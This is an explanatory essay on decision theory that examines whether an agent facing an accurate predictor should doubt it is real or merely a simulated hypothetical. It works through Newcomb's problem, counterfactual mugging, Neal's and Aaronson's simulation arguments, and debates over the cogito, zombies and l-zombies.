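# Doubting Whether One Is Real or a Hypothetical in Another Agent's Mind

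## What would it mean to be a hypothetical in someone else's mind?

An agent whose choices others can predict may doubt whether it is the real agent or only a hypothetical version of itself that a predictor is considering. The doubt entered decision theory through Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when a good predictor has already predicted the choice, which Robert Nozick first published in 1969. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the doubt can rescue causal decision theory (CDT), a leading theory of rational choice, in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), and they cite versions of the doubt from 2005 onwards. It has no settled name. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, calls it "self-indication uncertainty", while a writer called eva describes it in terms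 of ghosts in the forum essay *Decision Theory but also Ghosts*.

Suppose you apply for a job as a night guard in a warehouse. The interviewer wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they were sure to get away with it, so she pictures you at work at three in the morning, with the cameras off and a tray of watches within reach. The guard she pictures believes the scene is real, and that the interview took place weeks ago and went well. If that guard pockets a watch, you don't get the job. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a similar interviewer, who is either a superb judge of character or able to read the applicant's source code. The paper uses the example to make a different point, that doing something once at random can have different consequences from doing it routinely.

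Now suppose you find yourself in the warehouse at three in the morning with the cameras off. You remember getting the job, but so does the guard the interviewer is imagining. The doubt is that what you now seem to observe may be part of what another agent is supposing in order to decide something, and may not have actually happened. A hypothetical is a situation that another agent works out, in thought or by computation, in order to decide something, and that does not actually happen. The predictor is the agent who forecasts what you would do and acts on the forecast.

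*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* compares the doubt to waking up briefly unsure whether one is "Real Alice" or "Dream Alice". The comparison conveys the feeling well enough, but a dream is private, and usually nobody acts on what the dreamer does in it. ARCHES also gives a closer example, in which a player in a game is unsure whether a move is taking place in its own reasoning or in an opponent's model of that reasoning.

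### How much of you the predictor needs

A hypothetical can be very detailed or barely sketched. The most detailed kind is a full simulation, in which the predictor runs a process that goes through your thoughts one after another. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor would need a full simulation to be almost perfectly accurate about a person who has time to reconsider. If functionalism is right, and having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of, then the simulated person is conscious and cannot tell whether they are real or simulated. Neal concedes that such a simulation is beyond present technology and may be beyond any possible technology.

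Most predictions are much cruder than a full simulation. The interviewer, who has met you for forty minutes, imagines a guard with your manner and roughly your scruples. In *Decision Theory but also Ghosts*, eva counts even such sketches as "ghosts", meaning things that have experiences and may believe they are physically real, but aren't. Examples include characters in stories and the imagined author a reader argues with while reading. One commenter on the essay looked for the lower limit of this broad definition. The commenter wrote that rocks, calculators and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, cannot imagine anyone, so nobody need worry about being a ghost in one. Between the rock and the full simulation, the commenter found only "wispy" cases, with no obvious point where they stop.

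In the most minimal case, the predictor never runs anything that resembles you. A program can sometimes prove what another program would output without running it, so a predictor with your source code might prove that you would leave the watches alone. The question of what this guard does at three in the morning then has a definite answer, though no guard, real or simulated, has made the choice. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify even with a bare prediction, because whether something counts as you might depend only on how it behaves, and an accurate prediction matches your choice. On that view, the prediction is a copy of you, meaning a second instance of your reasoning that reaches the same conclusions from the same apparent evidence.

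The doubt seems harder to understand when the hypothetical is less detailed. "I might be that simulated person" is strange but intelligible. Many people will not know how to interpret "I might be the answer to a question about a program", because it is unclear whether anyone would exist to be mistaken. People who raise this doubt therefore need to say which kind of hypothetical they mean, and they often do not.

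### Vats, simulations and stray brains

Philosophers have long discussed sceptical hypotheses, in which your experience is just as it is now but your ordinary beliefs are false. In the best known, scientists keep your brain alive in a vat and feed it signals. A newer one, from physics, is that you are a Boltzmann brain, a brain with false memories that random fluctuations of matter have formed for a moment. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very likely die out before reaching a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own evolutionary history, or we almost certainly live in such a simulation.

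Being a hypothetical belongs with these cases, but three questions set it apart: whether another agent produces the appearance, whether that agent acts on what you decide, and whether there is also a real you.

| Supposition | Another agent produces the appearance | That agent acts on what you decide | There is also a real you |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical in a predictor's mind | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a rule |
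| Brain in a vat | Yes | Not in the usual story | No, the brain is you |
| Bostrom's simulation | Yes | The argument does not need it | The argument does not need one |
| Boltzmann brain | No | No | No |

The doubt matters for action because of the last two columns. If you are a brain in a vat, your decision not to steal doesn't protect a watch or get anyone hired. If you are the guard the interviewer is imagining, the same decision gets a real person hired, and that person is you or someone very like you. A hypothetical agent has causal effects in the actual world through the predictor, and it may care a good deal about them.

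Whether an appearance is a hypothetical depends on how someone uses it, not on the equipment that produces it. If the scientists with the vat watch whether you steal in order to decide whether to trust your twin, whose mind works just as yours does, they are using the vat to run a hypothetical. A simulation of the past could also become one if its makers wanted to use it to learn what some living person would do.

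Doubting whether you are a hypothetical can also be narrower in scope than doubting whether you are a brain in a vat. A brain in a vat may be wrong about nearly everything outside itself. The guard the interviewer imagines is wrong about the date, the cameras and having been hired, but right that warehouses exist and that employers dislike theft. The doubt also rests on someone having the reason and ability to predict you, whereas Bostrom's argument rests on how many simulated people there are.

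### Degrees of belief, and beliefs about who one is

To describe the doubt more precisely, we need to measure it as a credence, a degree of belief written as a number between 0 and 1. A prior is the credence you have before a given observation, and updating means replacing it with your credence conditional on what you observed. Some of the core ideas go back to a 1763 paper by Thomas Bayes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*.

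In the guard example, the cameras are off one night in five, so your prior that they are off tonight is 0.2. Each camera has a light that is always dark when the cameras are off. A loose connection also makes it dark on a quarter of the nights when they are running. You look up and see that the light is dark. In a hundred nights, you would expect the light to be dark on twenty nights with the cameras off and twenty with them running (a quarter of eighty). The cameras are off on half of the nights when the light is dark, so your credence that they are off tonight should rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

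The calculation starts from the observation that the light is dark. Suppose instead that the interviewer is imagining a guard who looks up at a dark light. Then the light is dark because she chose to suppose it, not because of the loose connection. The doubt is about whether you should take the observation as a report on how things are. An obvious and serious worry is that an agent who questions this freely could learn nothing from anything it sees.

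"I am the guard in her head" is also a self-locating belief, one about who, where or when you are, as opposed to what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces the idea with a story by the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn sack about the mess. Perry already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. When he realized that he was that shopper, he came to believe "I am making a mess".

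David Lewis offered a purer case, in which two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. In the warehouse, you might likewise know the interviewer's whole procedure, that she first pictures a guard and later hires one, and still not know whether you are the pictured guard or the hired one.

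Some of this uncertainty is partly uncertainty about what the world is like. *Against Self-Location* (2024) separates "pure" self-locating uncertainty, where all the positions you might occupy belong to the same possible world, from a "superficial" kind, where they belong to different worlds. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has the superficial kind. Doubt about being a hypothetical can be of either kind. If the interviewer is certain to simulate you and then hire you, both guards exist in one world and your uncertainty is pure. If she hires you only when the simulated guard behaves, some worlds contain a simulated guard and no real one, so wondering which guard you are partly involves wondering whether a real guard was hired. *Against Self-Location* adds that the pure case is an idealisation, because nobody knows exactly which world they are in.

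### Two cases with money in them

Decision theorists argue about prediction using a few stock cases and two rival rules for choosing. Under causal decision theory, you choose the act whose effects have the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest expected value conditional on your doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast as one between efficacy and auspiciousness. The two usually go together. For example, studying for an exam helps you pass and is also a good sign that you will.

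They differ in Newcomb's problem. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor examined you earlier and put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box; otherwise it left the box empty.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
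|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal states several conditions that matter. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot look into the future. It fills the boxes before you start deliberating, and their contents don't change after that. You then have ample time to think and may change your mind. You play only once, so you have no reputation to protect, and you know the rules and how reliable the predictor is.

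The causal argument for two-boxing is that it leaves you $1,000 better off in either column. The evidential argument for one-boxing is that people who one-box mostly find a million dollars. If the predictor is right with probability *R* whichever way you choose, one-boxing has an expected value of *R* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing has the higher expected value once *R* exceeds 0.5005, so the evidential argument only requires a predictor slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

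Counterfactual mugging is a later and nastier thought experiment. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines that Omega, the forum's usual name for a superhumanly good and perfectly honest predictor, tells you it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would have paid on tails. You learn of the game only after the toss, so you had no chance to commit in advance, and you will never meet Omega again. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all parallel worlds, so you can't console yourself that many other versions of you are collecting the prize.

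The case depends on the difference between an act and a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each observation you might make. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once you learn that the coin fell tails, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. Updateless decision theory was designed for conflicts like this, and it recommends following the policy that was best according to the agent's prior.

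The same structure can arise without a superhuman predictor. In a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But Bob reasons well about Alice, so if she is the sort of player who shows low cards, he will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws high. That policy costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing her card costs 25 cents every time. To interpret a hidden card, Bob has to work out what Alice would do with each card, so his reasoning includes a hypothetical Alice holding a card that the real Alice doesn't have.

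Similarly, when the coin lands heads, Omega must work out whether you would pay if told "tails", which requires considering a you who has been told "tails". So someone who hears "tails" and goes to pay is part of the scenario whichever way the coin fell.

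## Why would an accurate predictor give an agent reason to doubt it is real?

The imagined guard and the you who hears "tails" raise a doubt only if they would be conscious. The usual argument that such a person would be conscious starts from the question of how the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right so often, which Neal (2006) thought philosophers had overlooked. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal answers that the predictor runs the full simulation described earlier. On a functionalist view, the simulated person is conscious and can't tell that they are simulated. You have no evidence that the simulated person lacks, so if you know that such a predictor is at work, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulated one.

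People reject several of these steps, but most of the dispute is about whether accurate prediction really takes a simulation.

### Why prediction might take a copy

Much of what people do is easy to predict, but you can make your choice depend on anything you like, which makes it harder to predict. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, a blog post from November 2005, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a player who, in front of the boxes, remembers a summer camp counsellor who once gave a lecture about hidden candy bars. The player counts the letters in the names of the camp and the counsellor and in "candy bar", and gets 27. Because 27 is odd, and opening only one box would be an odd thing to do, the player decides to open one box. To get this right, a predictor needs to know about the counsellor, the candy bars and the player's taste in puns. Aaronson adapts a term from computer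 science and calls the task "you-complete", because anyone who can do it can also predict everything else about you.

Your surroundings can also affect your choice. A memory might surface while you deliberate, or your pencil lead might break halfway through a calculation, and either could change your mind. Neal argues in the 2026 paper that to be right 9,999 times in 10,000, a predictor would have to measure your brain, simulate your thoughts and surroundings faster than real time, and fill the boxes before you sat down to think.

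One reader of the blog post objected that people have limited minds and can't base a choice on just any detail of their lives. Aaronson replied that the predictor only has to capture the choice and whatever might affect it, and that this already creates a second instance of you, at least for the moment of choosing. The doubt would then apply to your thoughts about the boxes, but perhaps not to your thoughts at breakfast.

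Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, gives the more general reason that no test seems able to distinguish a perfect predictor of your actions from a second copy of you. If two things both respond to every situation just as you would, it is hard to justify calling one of them you and the other only a model. This argument may reach its conclusion too quickly. Matching your behaviour makes the predictor equivalent to you for an outside observer, but it leaves open whether the predictor has a point of view from which to wonder about anything. A functionalist would want to know how it works inside before answering that.

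The idea is older than these texts. Neal says in a 2006 footnote that he wrote a paper on it about twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. David Lewis had come close in 1979, when he wrote that the best way to predict someone would be to make a replica and see what it does. As Neal points out, Lewis apparently didn't notice that the person choosing might then be the replica.

### What the doubt is worth in dollars

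Suppose you know that the predictor runs one simulation of you. Two people are then in your position, and nothing you know favours being one or the other, so your credence that you are the simulated one is 0.5. (Dividing credence is harder when the number of copies is itself uncertain.) If you are real, your choice determines which boxes you carry away. If you are simulated, your choice causes the predictor to fill the real opaque box or leave it empty. Neal sets out what the real participant ends up with in each case:

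| | You are real, the simulation one-boxes | You are real, the simulation two-boxes | You are simulated, the real you one-boxes | You are simulated, the real you two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The gain depends on which of the two you are, but not on what the other one does. So CDT needs only your credence about which you are:

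0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Causal decision theory, best known for recommending two boxes, here favors one-boxing by $499,500, without any backward causation. Evidential decision theory (EDT) also favors one-boxing, by $999,000 × *R*, where *R* is the predictor's accuracy. When *R* is close to 1, that is about double the causal figure. Neal explains the difference by there being two of you. Each of you causes an expected gain of $499,500, and together you account for the $999,000 difference between both one-boxing and both two-boxing.

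Under CDT, one-boxing can be the better choice even if you think you are probably real. If your credence in being simulated is *c*, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever *c* × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − *c*) × $1,000, which is true for any *c* above about 0.001. Someone who gave this argument a 2% chance of being right, with even odds of being simulated if it is and almost none otherwise, would have a credence of about 0.01 in being simulated, which is still well above that threshold.

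Nozick strengthened the case for two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes. Whatever the friend saw, they would want you to take both. Neal answered in 2006 that you may be in a simulation that the predictor runs without the friend. A friend who is there and understands the situation will advise taking one box, presumably because they can't be sure the boxes they see are real either.

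One could object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because participants are meant to know that someone has already filled the boxes or left them empty, along with the rest of the setup, and a person who may be simulated doesn't know that. Neal accepts that one could exclude the case on these grounds. But if near-perfect prediction requires simulating the participant, excluding the case means that Newcomb's problem with a near-perfect predictor can't arise.

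### Does the simulated person care who gets paid?

The calculation assumes that you would want the real participant to have the money even if you were the simulation, which presumably stops existing soon after the choice. Aaronson treats this preference as part of the setup. In a version of the argument on the website Constructor Theory, the simulated player likewise opens one box so that the real player wins as many puppies as possible.

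Suppose instead that you would not care at all about the real participant if you were the simulation. You should then ignore the possibility that you are simulated, because if you are, nothing you do matters to you. CDT and EDT therefore disagree again, with CDT recommending two boxes and EDT one.

The simulated you needs very little concern for the real participant to avoid this. Suppose you are equally likely to be simulated or real, and let *w* be how much the simulated you values a dollar going to the real participant, compared with how much the real you values a dollar of your own. One-boxing is better when *w* × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, so *w* only has to be above 0.001. Many people would give up a dollar so that a stranger could have several thousand, and the real participant is much closer to you than a stranger.

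Neal doubts that a simulation's complete indifference to the real participant is coherent. It would require caring about "me" regardless of how much anyone resembles me. But who you are changes from minute to minute, so the same attitude would leave you indifferent to your own future self, and an egoist cannot want that. This argument seems hasty, because the egoist can reply that tomorrow's self will continue the present stream of experience, whereas the real participant was never going to be the simulation's future. In a safer version of the argument, in the 2006 paper, Neal supposes that you always meant to give the money to a worthy charity, so it hardly matters which of you receives it.

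### Several unreliable simulations

With a single simulation, you gain nothing by choosing at random. If you and the simulation each one-box with probability *p*, your expected payoff is *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is highest when *p* is 1. Aaronson uses the same formula to show that tossing a coin does not avoid the problem.

But a predictor who can't measure a brain perfectly might run several simulations, adding some randomness to each to represent what it doesn't know, and go with the majority. Neal works through the case of three. Suppose that you and all three simulations one-box with probability *p*. The chance that at least two of the three one-box, so that the predictor fills the opaque box, is

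*q* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

and the expected payoff is *q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000. This is highest when *p* is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes roughly once in 6,000 times. The reason is that one stray simulation no longer empties the box; it takes two. Two-boxing that rarely brings in about 16.7 cents on average from the transparent box and costs about 8.3 cents in missing millions, so it beats always one-boxing by some eight cents.

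The same value of *p* comes out when you reason from the inside. Your credence is 1/4 that you are real and 3/4 that you are one of the simulations. If you are a simulation, your choice matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The gain from one-boxing is therefore

3/4 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000

and it is zero at exactly the *p* given above. If all of you were certain to one-box, no single simulation could tip the majority, and each of you would have reason to take both boxes. If all of you two-boxed a little more often than once in 6,000 times, ties between the other two would be common enough to give each of you reason to one-box. Neal concludes that it is a mistake to think of the real and simulated participants as one person who must always choose alike, since the eight cents depend on their sometimes choosing differently.

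### Predicting without a copy

Many predictions don't require anything like a copy of the agent. Aaronson's *PHYS771 Lecture 18* describes a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next. It was right at least 70% of the time for most people, because most people are bad at typing randomly. The program used only a few statistics about key presses, so it contained nobody who could wonder whether they were real.

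An accuracy of 70% is far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to recommend one-boxing. Newcomb's problem can therefore arise without any simulation, and Neal devotes much of the 2026 paper to realistic cases. The predictor sorts people into categories and bases its predictions on how often people in each category have one-boxed before. In one case, the participants come from a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, two groups that differ in religion, diet, reading and perhaps bowling scores. The predictor uses differences of this kind to reach 80% accuracy, but the participants don't know which ones. Because this predictor doesn't simulate anyone, participants have no reason to doubt that they are real, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes.

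Neal thinks that CDT is right about these cases, and compares them to a standard example in which a lesion causes both lung cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Almost everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke in that case. Smoking is evidence that they have the lesion, but abstaining wouldn't remove it. In the town, upbringing and the other factors correspond to the lesion. Neal also imagines a predictor that fills the opaque box for every participant if most of the population would one-box, and for none otherwise. One-boxers there expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor, but within any one population the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

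A committed evidential theorist may not accept the comparison. Either way, these cases show that a predictor's good record is not enough to make you doubt that you are real. You also need some reason to think that it got its record by simulating people. In 2006 Neal put the burden of proof on those who believe in a near-perfect predictor that uses neither simulation nor backward causation, asking them to give at least a hint of how it would work.

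A commenter on Aaronson's blog post described a way to predict people without simulating anybody. If Aaronson's solution became famous, the commenter wrote, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew and accepted it. It would then expect nearly everyone to one-box, and taking both boxes would be the better choice. The comment is partly a joke, but it rightly suggests that people who have settled on a theory of what to do are easier to predict than people who decide by counting letters. They are also the people most likely to have heard the argument.

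Cooper and colleagues suggest that a bare prediction can count as a copy of you because it matches your choice. If so, you might be an entity in the predictor's mind even if the predictor runs no simulation. They also extend the argument to a mediocre predictor. A predictor that is right 75% of the time performs like one that tosses a coin, simulates you on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. One-boxing is then worth $750,000 on average and two-boxing $251,000. Your credence in being simulated would be 1/4 or 1/3, depending on the rule for dividing credence among copies, and by the earlier calculation CDT would favour one-boxing by $249,250 or about $332,667, respectively.

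The town of Norwegians and Italians is an awkward case for this proposal. The same method could model a predictor with 80% accuracy as simulating you three times in five and guessing the rest of the time, but a participant who knew that the predictor used only statistics would know that it simulated no one. The reason Cooper and colleagues give applies best to a prediction that is certain to match your choice, and much less clearly to one that tends to match it because of your ancestry.

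Nesov has a different reply to people who think a predictor could reason about you in general terms without ever simulating you. You couldn't tell from the inside which of these the predictor was doing. If you could, you could act differently in the two cases, and the general reasoning would then give a different answer from the simulation, which a predictor who reasons well won't allow. On Nesov's view, the world you seem to be in may not need to exist any more than the setting of a story does, though this story has a precise purpose.

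This shows that your choice can't depend on which method a good predictor uses, but not that general reasoning about you contains anyone who could ask whether they are real. If you only want to know how to choose, though, that may be enough, because the predictor's answer follows your reasoning either way. This isn't true in the town, where the predictor looks at church lists or bowling scores, which stay the same however you reason about the boxes.

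### Copies that may be impossible, or empty

Physics may not allow the simulation. Under classical physics, a predictor could in principle measure every molecule in your body and calculate what happens next. But in quantum physics, nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state while leaving the original undisturbed, a result called the no-cloning theorem. Nobody knows whether a person's choices depend on details that fine. Neal guesses that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being quite similar to you, but that for some people this being would have a significant chance of choosing differently.

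Aaronson thinks the only hope of escaping such puzzles is that minds cannot be copied, but he warns that the puzzles are not evidence for this. The theorem also does not prevent anyone from copying software. A predictor could exactly duplicate an artificial intelligence (AI) running on an ordinary digital computer and, if the AI's surroundings were also artificial, predict it perfectly. Neal treats this as a separate problem, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one.

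Limits on copying make it less likely that anyone will ever face a near-perfect predictor. They matter less to someone who has already watched one predict correctly hundreds of times. That record is some evidence that either the limits don't apply or the predictor is using a magic trick, as some of Aaronson's readers suspected.

A perfect simulation of you might have no experiences. Philosophers call a being that behaves like a person but feels nothing a zombie. If the simulation is a zombie and you know that you are not one, you know that you are not the simulation. Neal thinks that you should then treat the case like prediction from categories, and so take both boxes, but doesn't argue for this. However, the zombie, which by assumption goes through the same steps, will also conclude that it is conscious and therefore real. It will take both boxes, so the predictor will leave your opaque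 box empty.

In a footnote, Neal raises a further worry but sets it aside. If you knew that a predictor could simulate your thoughts accurately, you would have to take seriously the possibility that there is no real participant and no money, only the simulation. Neal says that this concern would "loom large" in reality. The possibility shrinks the advantage of one-boxing but doesn't reverse it, because neither choice gains anything if nobody real is going to be paid. With credence 0.9 that there is no real participant, and the rest divided evenly as before, one-boxing is still ahead by $49,950. This assumes that nothing else depends on your choice, but someone who runs a simulation with no real participant presumably wants to find something out, and you may have no idea what.

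## Can an agent tell from the inside that it is real?

Someone standing in front of the predictor's boxes might hope to settle the doubt by reflecting on their own mind. René Descartes made the best-known attempt to do this in his *Meditations* (1641). He supposed that a supremely powerful deceiver was misleading him about everything, including the existence of the sky, the earth and all bodies. He still could not doubt his own existence, because the deceiver would need someone to deceive. The usual summary is "I think, therefore I am", which philosophers call the cogito.

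The guard in the interviewer's mind can reason in the same way. If she is running a full simulation of him, and such a simulation is conscious, he is right that he exists. But he is wrong that he is in a warehouse and that someone hired him. He can't use the cogito to tell whether he is a real guard or a conscious simulated one, because Descartes had already doubted the existence of his room and body before he reached it. The cogito might still reassure someone who worries that he is a hypothetical the interviewer supposes without simulating anybody.

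### Hamlet also thinks

In 1962 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka pointed out that Hamlet thought many things, and asked whether it followed that Hamlet existed. Kallay quotes the example in *"To be or not to be" and "Cogito, ergo sum"* but sides with Hintikka's critics. According to Ciprotti's *Hintikka on Descartes's Cogito* (2009), Hintikka took the cogito to be a statement that verifies itself, not a deduction from facts about oneself. If you say "I don't exist", your saying it proves you wrong. But this only works if somebody actually says it, so Hamlet would be no more real if Shakespeare had given him the line "I exist".

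McGinn develops a similar worry in *Existence and the Cogito* by setting out the cogito in steps: I have the property of thinking, whatever has a property exists, so I exist. The same steps would prove that Santa Claus exists, since he has a beard. The philosopher Alexius Meinong held that some objects have properties without existing. If he was right, the self might be one of them, like Sherlock Holmes, who also thinks. Being certain that you think doesn't rule this out, because it is just as certain that Holmes is a detective.

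McGinn's best reply is that thoughts are particular events, and real events must happen in something real. Holmes, for example, can't have real indigestion because he is fictional. So if you know that real thinking is happening, you can infer that something real is thinking. McGinn admits that this principle is open to doubt and much less obvious than the cogito seemed. The argument also doesn't show that the thinker is a single self. You might be mistaking a collection of thoughts for one self, as you might mistake a distant swarm of bees for one large animal.

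The reply rules out your being a merely supposed guard only if you already know that your thoughts are really occurring and are not just part of what someone supposes about you. The fact that they seem to be occurring is not enough to show this, because a novelist can write that Holmes's thoughts seem that way to him too.

### Arguments that a ghost can also use

*Decision Theory but also Ghosts* begins with its author eva's childhood objection to the cogito: maybe I only think that thinking implies existing, and it doesn't. The essay's main claim is that no argument for your own reality is valid, where a valid argument is one that always leads you to correct conclusions, or at least shifts your credence in the right direction on average. Arguments for your own reality fail this standard because a ghost can use the same argument and be wrong. Ghosts will reason this way because the most accurate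 way to predict you is to model someone making your inferences, including whichever one convinces you that you are real.

Suppose your credence that you are a ghost is 0.1, and a ghost would find some argument for its own reality exactly as convincing as the real you would. Then finding the argument convincing is no evidence either way, and your credence should stay at 0.1. eva writes as if the thought "Maybe I'm a ghost" should enter your mind and never leave. This reasoning supports that only in the sense that reflection can't rule out the possibility. It doesn't show that the possibility is likely.

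People who feel sure they are real often argue that their experience is more detailed than anyone could simulate or would bother simulating. eva answers that a crude simulation could contain a function that checks for details and always returns "true". eva imagines people who are very crude simulations and have never noticed anything missing.

This shows that a sketch can give the same verdict as you, but perhaps not that it has the same evidence. Suppose that while looking at the watches you multiply 37 by 43 and get 1,591. The interviewer imagined no such calculation, so if you can know that you went through the steps, you know that you aren't the guard she imagined. eva could reply that the interviewer might also imagine a guard who believes he has just done a sum. But in a sketch this belief may be only a label, with nobody to whom anything seems true. Whether you can rule out being the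 sketch then depends on whether you have any evidence beyond the belief.

A second argument relies on a secret. You choose "potato" as a password, never do anything that would reveal it, and conclude that you must be real because you know it. eva replies that the predicted version of you may have picked a different word and be just as confident. Your conclusion doesn't depend on which word you chose, so the predictor can get your behaviour right even if it gets the password wrong. If your behaviour did depend on the word, the predictor would only need to know roughly how often you would choose each one.

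eva also imagines people who think, as you might, that their minds are too complicated for eva to imagine. This belief helps make them predictable, because many of them betray eva when they expect to get away with it. As a result, eva trusts people less when they seem to think that eva can't follow their reasoning.

One commenter objected that the argument assumes ghosts have qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how a toothache feels. The commenter thought this assumption was dubious and possibly fatal to the argument. eva denied making it, saying that ghosts only need to believe they have qualia, because then your own belief that you have them can't prove you aren't a ghost. eva accepted that this contradicts the cogito. The commenter answered that anyone who thinks they might lack qualia does lack them, by definition. eva couldn't see how a little doubt would make someone's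 whole experience disappear. The commenter's last reply, that you can doubt a concept you call "qualia" without doubting your own experience, was better.

That reply assumes that having experiences gives you a way of knowing about them that a ghost with the same beliefs would lack. This way of knowing is surprisingly hard to identify.

### How do you know that you are aware of anything?

In *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?* (2003), the philosopher Fred Dretske assumes that you know you are conscious and asks how. If you see a bottle of beer in the fridge and then close your eyes, you stop seeing the bottle but it doesn't change. So nothing about the bottle reveals that you are seeing it. A zombie might have an identical bottle in its fridge without being aware of it.

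Pain looks like a better case, because a pain that nobody feels doesn't seem to be a pain. If you have a toothache, then, you can't be a zombie. Dretske answers by inventing the word "crock" for a rock that you are seeing. There are no crocks if you are a zombie, so if you know that there are crocks in your garden, you know that you aren't a zombie. But a crock looks exactly like a rock, so to know that it is a crock, you must already know that you are seeing it. Similarly, if you subtract your awareness from a pain, you are left with a bodily condition that Dretske calls "protopain", which a zombie could also have. You would still have to explain how you know that you have pain and not just protopain.

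Dretske accepts the obvious answer, that an agent can tell by introspection, but he thinks "introspection" is only a label for whatever way of knowing we have. He knows there is beer in the fridge because he sees a bottle with recognisable features. He also knows that he has experiences, but he never comes across them the way he comes across a bottle.

Other philosophers, including Charles Siewert and David Chalmers, hold that just having an experience justifies you in believing that you have it. Dretske objects that neither explains how having an experience makes you aware that you have it. Joseph Levine, who holds a similar view, admits that he has no idea how this works. But Dretske's standard may be too strict. He expects you to learn any fact by being aware of some object that reveals it, and knowledge of your own awareness might be the only exception. If so, he has found a gap in our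 theories of self-knowledge, which is much less worrying than finding that we might lack the knowledge itself.

Dretske also rejects the argument that, if zombies have no beliefs, nobody can falsely believe that they aren't a zombie, so the belief may be reliable enough to count as knowledge. Suppose that people can't live without a certain trace element, and someone believes on a whim that their body contains it. Nobody alive could be wrong in believing this, but the person doesn't know it, because they believe it only on a whim. The argument also wouldn't help against eva's ghosts, which might have beliefs without experiences.

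### People whom nobody runs

Benja Fallenstein offers a different defence, which doesn't depend on special evidence of one's own awareness. Fallenstein imagines "l-zombies" (logical zombies), people who could have existed but don't. A possible program would compute all of an l-zombie's thoughts if anybody ran it, including "I think, therefore I am". Nobody ever runs it, so the l-zombie is never conscious.

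Fallenstein doubts that there are any l-zombies, because the universe may well be large enough for every physically possible brain to exist somewhere. But nobody can be certain of that, so we can still ask how people should reason in a smaller universe where only some possible people ever live.

Suppose you live in this smaller universe and refuse to update on the fact that you are having experiences, because an l-zombie's program would also produce the claim to have them. You would then have to conclude that you are almost certainly an l-zombie, because possible people vastly outnumber actual ones. If people differed in only 300 independent yes-or-no respects, there would be about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible people, compared with roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

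Fallenstein gives several replies to the objection that your surroundings seem to follow simple laws and are therefore more likely to be real than a random jumble. Nobody has worked out the exact laws yet. Some possible people are also programmed to start with memories of evidence for simple laws that don't hold. And even if the laws are simple, your main reason to think they would produce you is that you are here, a fact you have refused to use.

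Fallenstein finds this conclusion unacceptable and avoids it by considering what would happen if everyone followed the same rule. If you decide to update on your experience and believe that you exist, your l-zombie counterparts will "decide" the same, and a huge number of them will be wrong. But none of them is conscious, so everyone who actually experiences the thought is right. The errors therefore seem harmless, so Fallenstein provisionally accepts "I think, therefore I am."

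This defends a habit, and it wouldn't satisfy Dretske, who wants to know what your belief is based on. The rule also makes every conscious thinker right about being conscious, but it doesn't make them all right about being outside a simulation. If a predictor runs one conscious simulation of you, and you both believe you are the real one, one of you is wrong. Fallenstein allows for this, concluding only that we probably either live in a simulation or have roughly the right idea of how the world works.

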